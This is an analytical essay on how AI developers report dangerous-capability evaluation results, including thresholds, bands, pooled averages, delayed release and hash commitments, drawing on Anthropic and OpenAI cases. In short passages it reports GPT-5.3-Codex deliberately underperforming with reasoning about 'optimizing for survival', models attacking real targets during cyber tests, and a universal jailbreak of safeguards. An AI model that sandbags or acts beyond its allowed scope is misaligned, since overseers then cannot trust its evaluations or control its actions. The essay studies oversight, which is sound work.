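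One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the answer with the rest. METR's original review classed this as a significant issue because the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR removed the objection from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

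METR also criticised the survey's wording. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can judge such questions well, since its own randomised trials had shown how poorly developers estimate the effect of AI on their work. It recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter their own percentage.

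Two further objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. AI could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose the research direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without arguing that AI research would be automated before them. METR thought it probably would be but wanted to see the argument.

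METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. Readers could not have told from Anthropic's one-line verdict that the company had not shown it to be right, and the published summary of the survey was misleading on the point that mattered.

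### What a reader of the verdict cannot see

A pass/fail statement doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold. In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4 scored 2.53 and Sonnet 4 scored 1.70, both under the 2.8 threshold. A public statement that each was "below 2.8" would have hidden, from regulators as well as rivals, the difference that led the company to protect the two models differently.

The verdict also omits the uncertainty in the score. Assuming normally distributed error and no other information about the model, a score of 62 in the hypothetical case leaves about a 5% chance that the true level is 70 or more if the test's standard error is 5 points, and about a 21% chance if it is 10 points. The developer would announce "below 70" in both cases. Developers could publish the probability with the verdict without stating the score, but a rival that knew the standard error could then calculate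 the score.

The result also depends on the rule for counting successes. On Cyber Range, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would pass 97% of the time. This lenient rule suits a test for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can also keep trying. A developer that required success in most attempts could record a fail for the same model from the same transcripts.

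Elicitation is the hardest part for an outsider to judge from a summary. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its simulated network attacks, while an older model, GPT-5.2-thinking, succeeded in all of them. Irregular ran the older model with its own agent software and the newer one with OpenAI's, so the gap may reflect the tools more than the models. A model can also be wrongly reported as below a threshold because it underperforms deliberately, and better tools would not rule this out. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

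### Moving the line

If the developer in the hypothetical case lowers its threshold from 70 to 60, its model goes from "below" to "above" even though the model hasn't changed. Developers have more to gain from raising the threshold. A company whose new model has just scored 74 can avoid the cost of stronger safeguards by deciding that the danger starts at 80.

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times. Under the policy of March 2025, a model crossed the first such threshold if it could fully automate entry-level research work. Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would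 have crossed the old threshold, but would not meet the new one unless it also doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below both thresholds.

Smaller edits can matter just as much. The February 2026 policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that this could be read as doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and that it meant only the former. The choice could have decided the verdict on Opus 4.6. In the staff survey, the median estimate was that the model gave a 100% productivity gain, or a doubling. By that estimate, the model would have been at the threshold under the reading Anthropic rejected, though METR's doubts about such estimates apply here too.

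In July 2026 Anthropic settled another open case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace for unrelated reasons, but AI tools doubled it and so kept the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect the runaway improvement that the threshold is meant to catch. That view is defensible, but it means that Anthropic can still report "below" while AI accounts for half of the field's progress. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has proved difficult to turn into something measurable.

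A developer can also change a pass/fail result by changing the test. OpenAI added four scenarios to Cyber Range for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the model failed two of them. It passed 10 of the 11 older scenarios (91%) and 12 of the full set of 15 (80%). With a fixed cut-off of 85%, the model would have passed on the older scenarios and failed on the full set.

There are good reasons for many of these changes. Old tests become too easy, and early thresholds were guesses about dangers that researchers now understand better. Keeping every definition from 2023 would make verdicts comparable but increasingly irrelevant. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a log of the changes, so outsiders can at least see that a threshold has changed. Whenever developers change a definition, they could also report the verdict under both the old and the new one. Readers would then know whether the change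 had affected the result, though the extra verdict would reveal some more information about the model's capabilities.

### Public commitments and the Midas Project's complaint

The best argument for pass/fail verdicts is that they trigger commitments that other people can check. When a developer publicly reports that a model is above a threshold, or even that this "cannot be ruled out", it is committed to a published list of safeguards. An exact score of 62 creates no such obligation unless the developer has said what it will do at that score.

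A verdict can delay a developer's work and increase the computation it needs. After its "cannot rule out" verdict on Astra, OpenAI began to monitor all use of the model with tools and imposed its strictest security on all work involving the model. Eleven days after the verdict, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still paused until they met the new standard. It estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

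When a developer reports that a model has reached a threshold, outsiders with access can test whether the promised safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex before release. In about 10 hours it developed a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats safeguards across many different requests, and OpenAI published the finding. A report that a model is below the threshold triggers no new safeguards for outsiders to test, even though wrongly placing a model below the threshold is the more dangerous mistake.

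An outsider can challenge a company's compliance using only published documents, as a dispute over the same model showed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law within days of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High for cyberattacks, meaning protection against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. It said that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

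OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts. It had given this reading of the framework in the system card, where it called the existing wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

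Both sides have some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the framework, had given much the same interpretation as the Midas Project, that large-scale internal use of a High cyber model requires misalignment safeguards. But it had added the word "probably", which suggests the text was not entirely clear. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release, and that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

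OpenAI's defence is weakest on the autonomy finding. When OpenAI announced the framework's categories, it listed long-range autonomy as a research subject, not as a capability it tracks against thresholds. The obligation therefore depended on a second judgement that the public could not check against a threshold. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and it described the model's cyber results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use took place after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the Midas Project read the rule correctly, that admission strongly supports its case.

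The Midas Project could make this complaint without access to the model or a score, because it only had to compare a public rating with a public promise. It could not have contested the rating itself in the same way. A developer that watched the episode might conclude that rating a model "High" as a precaution invites legal trouble that quietly rating it below the threshold would avoid. Violations of SB 53 can lead to fines in the millions of dollars. In February 2026, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

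## Bands, risk labels and pooled results

A pass/fail verdict doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold. Developers can indicate the distance roughly with a numerical band, a verbal label such as "low risk", or an index that combines many tests. They can also publish an average across several companies without publishing any company's own result.

### Where the edges of a band must fall

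With five equal bands, the developer whose model scored 62 would report "between 60 and 79", which straddles the danger threshold of 70. A reader who considered all 100 scores equally likely started with a 30% chance that the model was at 70 or above, and the report raises it to 50%. The developer reveals more about the score than it would with "below 70", and the public is less sure that the model is below the threshold than it was before the report.

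A band conveys the safety conclusion only if every score in it leads to the same conclusion, so every threshold that readers rely on must be the lowest score of some band. If a regulator acts at 50 and the developer's own framework requires action at 70, the bands should be 0–49, 50–69 and 70–99. Dividing them further would reveal more about the exact score without helping anyone apply a threshold.

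Safety margins also add edges to the bands. With a margin of 10 points, the developer needs another edge at 60 and would have to report the 62 as "60 to 69". METR pointed out that even the lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was too broad to support a claim of "very low" risk, so the survey needed another edge.

Band edges also give developers a reason to repeat a test. Suppose a band edge is at 70, a model's true level is 74, and the test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The model has a 21% chance of scoring below 70 in one run, but a 51% chance of scoring below it at least once in three independent runs. A reported band is hard to trust unless the developer also states how many runs it made and which one it reported.

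### What a series of reports reveals

Suppose the developer reports its best score every month in bands of 40–54, 55–69, 70–84 and 85–99, and the score rises steadily. The developer first reports "55 to 69" in March and "70 to 84" in September. The score passed 55 between the February and March reports, and 70 between the August and September reports, so it took five to seven months to rise 15 points, or 2.1 to 3 points a month. A rival can also work out that the September score is between 70 and 73, although the band is 15 points wide, and that the developer will probably reach 85 five to seven months after it passed 70.

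Real scores jump when a new model arrives, so a rival's estimate would be rougher than this. Quarterly reports would widen the estimated range to between 1.7 and 5 points a month, but a model could then be above the threshold for almost three months before the public heard. The rate is also useful to the public because it shows how soon stronger safeguards will be due.

A single edge at the threshold doesn't fully hide how fast a developer's models are improving, because rivals can test the models it has already released. If they measured its best model at 46 in January and the developer first reports "70 or above" in September, the score rose by at least 24 points in eight months.

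### Normalised indices

A normalised index converts results from one or more tests to a scale with its own units. Suppose the developer multiplies each score by 1.5, adds 70, and publishes only the result. The model's score of 62 becomes 163, which readers can't interpret on its own. But the developer may also have published index values of 130 and 145 for two released models. If rivals can run the test on those models and find scores of 40 and 50, they can work out the formula and then the 62. To tell whether the model is below the threshold, the public needs the threshold in the same units, which is 175.

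Individual test results are harder to recover from an index that combines many tests, but rivals can still use the index to compare models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased internal system, Model 2, which scored about 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the company's capability index. The blogger thezvi, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, read the gap as only about a month of progress. He suspected that this estimate was too low, because Model 2 had gained much more on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. It scored 62.8% on that test, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

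If he is right, someone who saw only the index would have missed most of the change that matters for automated research. A general index is a poor basis for a safety conclusion because small changes in many harmless skills can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill.

### Verbal labels

A verbal risk label is like a band whose limits are not stated. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a summary table rating four catastrophic risks. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated novel types of these weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". For sabotage, Anthropic gave a rough size for the harm it meant, such as a 50% rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but the table gave the probability only in words.

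These labels can overlap. Just below the table, Anthropic called the risks "low for each of our priority threat models", including the three it had rated "very low". This can confuse readers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the next report on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the rating for automated research as unchanged at "low", although the February table had it at "very low".

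Anthropic can also report a change in risk while keeping the same label. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers learned that the risk had risen, but not by how much.

### The August 2026 change

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the successor to the sabotage category) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But it added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

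The main incident occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. According to ai.rud.is, they took 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its rating.

Anthropic's two statements can both be true. Suppose its arguments, if sound, imply a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, while the risk is 5% if they contain a serious mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 5%, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. If surprising incidents raise the chance of a mistake to 20%, the overall risk is about 1.1%. With a boundary at 0.5% between "very low" and "low", the label changes even though the arguments still give 0.1%. (All of these figures are invented.)

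A reader can therefore infer that Anthropic had become less confident in its reasoning, but the new label isn't good evidence that Anthropic's models had become more capable or that the company had measured a greater danger. Short summaries omit much of this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentioned the cybersecurity incidents but not Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still supported the old label.

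The two ratings are even harder to compare because the category changed between them. In February it covered innocent mistakes by AI models in high-stakes situations. The August version excluded such mistakes, as thezvi noted. The label rose even though the category was narrower in this respect.

He also found a logical problem with the old label. One of Anthropic's supporting claims in August was that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" and "very low" are separate bands, the overall risk had to be at least "low" regardless of the cybersecurity test results. The problem disappears if "low" includes "very low", but then changing the label from "very low" to "low" needn't mean the risk increased.

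Rivals learn little about capability from such a label, because it also reflects a model's behaviour and the developer's safeguards and confidence. In the same report, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", although the models had not changed. It raised the rating because it had discovered that its filters against biological misuse had been off for eleven months on traffic from about 50,000 contractors.

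The same mixture makes a label hard to contest. Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, reviewed the misalignment section, and Anthropic published the review. According to the review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If the opponents had prevailed, the published rating would have been "very low" on the same evidence, and no log or test result could have proved it false. The site ai.rud.is called the labels "the least interesting content in the document" and preferred specific claims that someone could disprove, such as the claim that Anthropic's monitoring sampled only 0.2% of the internal traffic on which the cyber incidents occurred.

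A risk label also doesn't show which side of a threshold a model is on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a model may be capable enough to require precautions even when the chance of catastrophe is small.

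The rating for novel weapons stayed at "low" while Anthropic rewrote the threshold behind it. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only the label would not know that the models might have met the old threshold.

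### Averages across developers

Pooling combines several developers' results so that the published figure does not describe any single company. METR did something similar in its 2026 report on four companies.

Suppose four developers score 48, 55, 62 and 75, and an independent body publishes the average, 60. Anyone can multiply by four to get the total of 240. The developer with the 62 subtracts its own score, divides the remaining 178 by three, and learns that its rivals average 59.3. The leader does the same and learns that the others average 55, which is 20 points behind it. In general, if n developers have an average of A and one of them scored x, that developer can calculate the average of the others as

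(nA − x) / (n − 1)

If only two developers take part, each can work out the other's exact score from the published average. If they scored 62 and 75, for example, the average would be 68.5. Each could double that to get 137, then subtract its own score.

A larger pool can fail in the same way. Three of the four developers could share their figures and work out the fourth. The three may not need to cooperate, because anyone who can run the test on three released models can work out the score of the one unreleased model. Changes in the average over time also reveal individual results. If only one developer has a new model and the average rises from 60 to 63, that developer's score rose by 12. If the developer with the 62 leaves the pool and the average falls from 60 to 59.3, anyone can calculate its score.

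Cryptographic methods let companies compute an average of their scores without showing the scores to anyone, including the body that publishes the average. A rival can still work out another company's score by subtraction, because this requires only the published average and figures the rival already has.

The average also doesn't show whether any model has reached the threshold. Here it is 60, below the threshold of 70, even though one model scored 75. The body could instead publish the number of developers at 70 or above, which here is one. The developer with the 75 would then learn that all its rivals are below the threshold, and the other three would learn that one of their rivals is above it. But a count of zero or four would reveal every developer's pass/fail result.

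### Why added noise does not help

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they publish totals based on people's confidential answers. One solution is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. The publisher adds enough random noise that the published figure would be almost equally likely whatever any one person had answered.

Formally, let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in one participant's record, and let M be the random procedure that produces the published figure. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

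P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, changing one developer's score can make any published result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. This limit holds even against a rival that knows all the other scores, so it covers the subtraction attack.

The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale must equal the largest effect one participant can have on the result, divided by ε. With four developers and scores from 0 to 99, one developer can move the average by up to 99/4, or about 25 points. With ε = 1, the scale is about 25 points and the standard deviation, which is √2 times the scale, is about 35 points.

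That much noise makes the figure useless. If the true average is 60, the published one has about a one-in-three chance of being 70 or above and about a one-in-seven chance of falling outside the 0 to 99 scale. Adding noise to the count of developers above the threshold works little better. With the same guarantee and whole-number noise, the published count would be correct only about 46% of the time when the true count is one.

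Differential privacy works for a census because one person hardly affects an average over millions. At ε = 1, reducing the noise to a standard deviation of 2 points would take about 70 developers, far more than there are at the frontier. With only four developers, the same noise level would require an ε of about 17.5, which allows one developer's score to make a result 40 million times as likely and so guarantees almost nothing. The protection also weakens with each repeated report. To keep a combined ε of 1 over four quarterly reports, the publisher would have to quadruple the noise in each, to a standard deviation of about 140 points on a 99-point scale.

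Noise would also make the published average harder to contest. An outsider who suspected a developer of submitting a false score could not prove it from the average, because the noise could explain almost any discrepancy.

### A finding that names nobody

Even an accurate pooled result seriously weakens accountability, because it doesn't identify the developer that must act. If the public learns that one of four developers has a model above 70, it can't tell which company's promised safeguards are now due. A watchdog can't compare the finding with that company's framework, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's, and customers can't avoid the product. The developer whose model scored 75 knows the finding is about its model, but it can stay silent and let people suspect the other three.

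The three developers whose models are below 70 have a reason to say so publicly, because it would clear them of suspicion. Once all three have done so, everyone knows which developer is above the threshold. The companies could prevent this by agreeing beforehand not to comment, but the agreement would protect the company with the dangerous model at the expense of the others.

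## Delayed release and sealed commitments

A developer can publish an exact score under its own name but delay the release to keep it from rivals for a time. The developer whose model scored 62 could announce "below 70" now and publish the exact score in six months. Outsiders would then have a precise claim to check, provided the developer didn't alter the result in the meantime.

### When to publish

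With a fixed delay, the developer chooses the publication date before it runs the test. Outsiders therefore can't infer anything about the score from the date, and those who know when the test took place can tell whether the developer is late.

The developer could instead publish once a newer model has overtaken the one it tested, which usually happens soon. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Thirteen models in turn set the record on that index between September 2024 and June 2026, and a record lasted 53 days on average. The public would wait longest for results on a model that is far ahead of the rest. Also, if the developer publishes because its own unreleased successor is better, rivals learn that the successor exists. The developer can avoid this by waiting until a publicly available model has overtaken the tested one.

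Developers can also wait to release a finding until someone has fixed the problem it describes. Software security works this way. A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maintainers and sets a deadline, then publishes when the deadline passes or a patch comes out, whichever is first. The wait keeps the flaw from attackers, and the deadline stops the maintainers from putting off the repair forever.

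Anthropic has used a 90-day deadline for flaws that its models find in other people's software. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days, and the target is 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

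Delayed release suits a method for defeating a safeguard, which the developer can repair. It suits a capability score less well, because the developer can't patch the score away. It can only add safeguards around the model, and it can always delay release by saying that they need more work. Software disclosure also depends on two parties with different interests, a researcher who sets the deadline and a maintainer who has to meet it. A developer that tests its own model has both roles, so nobody else can publish the finding if it misses the deadline.

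### What a delay hides

Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A score published six months late is therefore about 7 points out of date, but a rival that knows the trend can add the 7 points back. That estimate would usually be close, because a straight line fitted to the 13 record scores comes within 2.2 points of each one, or about two months of progress. Epoch's margin of error for the last record, set by Claude Fable 5, is larger than 2.2 points.

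A delay hides only how far a model departs from the trend. The same line predicts a record of about 168 for early November 2026, but the record that month reached 174, according to Epoch data displayed on the website Globaia. That is 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. A six-month delay would have hidden little beyond those 6 points. Delay therefore protects a developer best when its model is unexpectedly capable, which is also when the public most needs to know what it can do.

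Dangerous skills can improve suddenly while the index rises smoothly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two Anthropic models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The newer Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, which a rival could not have inferred from the earlier result. Anthropic announced the models two months apart, and the index's trend rises only about 2 points in that time.

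The trend can also change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A rival that kept using the old rate would have added 4 points to account for a six-month delay, when it should have added 7 or 8. If every developer delayed its results by six months, the public would notice such an acceleration six months late, while each developer would have current figures for its own models.

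### The timing rules in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy combines regular risk reports with extra ones for unusual models. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises a regular report every three to six months. Each describes its models as of a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date to avoid having to add very recent developments at short notice.

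A model that Anthropic starts using the day after a coverage date could therefore go about seven months without appearing in a risk report. The current report might take 30 days to come out, and the next one another six months. Two further rules can shorten the wait:

- When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks.
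- When it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. This rule covers risks from misalignment and automated research, but not from cyberattacks.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not on the first day of use, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Outsiders can't tell whether an analysis is late, because only Anthropic knows when it made its determination.

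### Claude Mythos Preview

An earlier version of these rules applied when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview. The company began using an early version of the model internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Before wider internal use, it reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours, a new step according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic later reported that staff came to use the model heavily for coding and generating data. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, the company announced the model and published a discussion of its risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, cites these weeks as an example of internal use whose risks the rules for public releases may fail to address.

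A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argued that the discussion came too late. Version 3.0 called for one whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic cited this rule in the system card and said that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. But the model was not open to the general public. Anthropic had given it to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, and to more than 40 other organisations. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. The post argued that if the April access counted as public deployment, so did the earlier access, and the discussion should have appeared then.

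A commenter answered that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model. Anthropic might have copied the passage in the system card from an older one, or drafted it when it was planning a general release. The post's author found this reading reasonable but pointed out that the policy would then have no rule for a model that only selected outsiders can use. The comments include no reply from Anthropic.

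The post also called it unclear whether Anthropic had met the 30-day rule. If Anthropic had determined on 24 February that the model posed significant additional risks, the discussion was due in late March. The discussion came on 7 April, which was on time only if Anthropic made that determination on 8 March or later, or not at all. Anthropic acknowledged that the risk from misalignment had risen but did not say whether the increase was significant.

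The complaint about public deployment is the more convincing, because it relies on how Anthropic itself applied the rule. In May, Anthropic revised its approach to these extra analyses without mentioning the dispute. Version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment.

The delay probably hid less from competitors than from the public. Google, which builds rival models, was a launch partner, though Anthropic did not say which partners had early access. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Glasswing partners had to keep their findings within the programme until May, when Anthropic let them share vulnerabilities with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

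Before the public heard of the model, Anthropic had decided to use it internally, after a one-day review, and to give it to selected companies. An analysis reproduced in the forum post quotes Anthropic as admitting it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally. Outsiders had no chance to look for that risk, though they might have missed it too. People can still punish a bad decision when they learn of it late, but they usually can't prevent it. After a six-month delay, about three newer models will typically have set records on Epoch's index, and few people will still be arguing about the old one.

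Developers can reduce this drawback by delaying only the score. A developer whose model scores 74 could announce that the model is above the threshold before deciding whether to deploy it, and publish the exact score six months later.

### How a commitment works

A delay also gives the developer time to change the result, for example from 74 to 68, without anyone outside knowing. The developer can rule this out by publishing a commitment at the start of the delay. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the result without revealing it. The developer makes one with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string.

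1. The developer writes a record that names the model, the test and the date, and gives the score of 62.
2. It generates a long random value, r, and keeps it secret along with the record.
3. It applies the hash function H to both and publishes the result, c = H(record, r).
4. Six months later, it opens the commitment by publishing the record and r.
5. Anyone can apply H to them and check that the result is c.

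A good commitment is "hiding", which means nobody can work out the record from c. It is also "binding", which means the developer can't find a different record and random value that produce the same c.

Without the random value r, a rival that knew the record's format could find the score by hashing 100 versions of the record, one for each score from 0 to 99, and seeing which one gave c. A laptop could do this in well under a second. If r is 256 random bits, the rival would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each score, which is far beyond any computer. The developer must store r carefully, because it can't open the commitment without r.

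To break binding, a dishonest developer could prepare two records in advance, one with a 62 and one with a 74, and vary the random values until both produced the same c. With SHA-3-224, a standard hash function, this would take about 2¹¹² attempts, which is also infeasible. Developers can commit to a model's weights in the same way, which some zero-knowledge proofs require.

### Anthropic's sealed vulnerability reports

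Anthropic published commitments of this kind when it announced Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and over 99% of them were not yet fully patched, so a detailed account would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published SHA-3-224 hashes of selected reports and working attacks, including ones on web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography libraries. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledged that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Similarly, a developer could seal a false score, and opening it later would show only that the score had not changed.

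The company later created a public ledger of such commitments. As of 2 November 2026, the ledger listed 7,349 of them (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629. Each entry starts with only a hash and a commitment date. Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery once it has told the maintainer. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw and publishes the underlying file so that anyone can check it against the hash.

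Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each file, and the list does not include a random value. Omitting it is probably safe for a vulnerability report, because nobody could guess a long technical description word for word, but it would be unsafe for a test score, which someone could guess.

The ledger also leaks some information about capability. Rivals can't read the sealed reports, but they can see how many there are, when Anthropic added them and, after a while, how serious the flaws are. A developer that sealed each dangerous-capability result as it arrived would reveal how often it ran tests, and a burst of tests might signal a new model. It could avoid this by publishing one commitment on the first of every month, even if it had no results to seal.

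### Refusing to open

A commitment stops a developer from changing a result but doesn't force the developer to publish it. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity checked Anthropic's progress about three weeks after the ledger's launch. Ten flaws were past the 90-day deadline and still sealed, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Garrity could count the overdue entries but not open them. By 2 November, the dashboard listed more than 90 public vulnerability records, including a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Garrity had criticised Anthropic for leaving out.

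Some entries will stay sealed for good. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding or learns that the flaw was already known, and it marks an entry as a duplicate if two of its findings turn out to be the same flaw. If it does either before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash and the date, so outsiders can't check the reason.

Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details of a finding, because the edited file has a new hash. Allowing withdrawals would defeat the purpose of committing to a test score, because a developer could commit to scores of 55, 62 and 74 for the same test, reveal whichever suited it, and withdraw the other two. A developer should publish only one commitment for each test, and say beforehand which test the commitment covers and when it will reveal the score.

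Outsiders also need to know when the developer made the commitment. Anthropic takes the commitment dates in its ledger from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hashes. Outsiders can be sure only that a file existed by the time one of them had a copy of its hash.

A developer that refuses to open a commitment will attract suspicion. Unlike the managers in Dye's model, it can't easily pretend to have no result, because it has already sealed one for a named test. But suspicion alone is a weak penalty, and the developer could say that it has lost the random value or that publication would now help attackers.

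The developer could make refusal much harder by giving the record and r to an outside body on the day it publishes c, with permission to release them on the agreed date. That body can check immediately that they match c, and it can publish the score even if the developer changes its mind. But the developer has to trust the body to keep the score of 62 secret until then.

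## Confidential filing with regulators

The developer whose model scored 62 could give the exact score to a government agency and tell the public only that the model is "below 70". Officials could compare the score with the threshold, and rivals would learn no more than the public as long as the agency kept the score secret. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for some confidential reporting. The rules differ greatly in how much detail the agency gets, and California's agency may never see the score.

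### What developers must file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

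A model that only the company's own staff use needs no transparency report. Instead, the company sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

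SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain or by when a company must assess an internal model. The timing depends on the company's framework, which must describe how the company assesses internal-use risk. The company must then follow that framework. For the model that scored 62, "we tested it in May and it was below our threshold" might be an adequate summary. Cal OES would then have only a pass/fail result, which the public would not see.

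New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act follows SB 53 closely and also requires summaries of internal-use assessments. Unlike SB 53, it requires developers to send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

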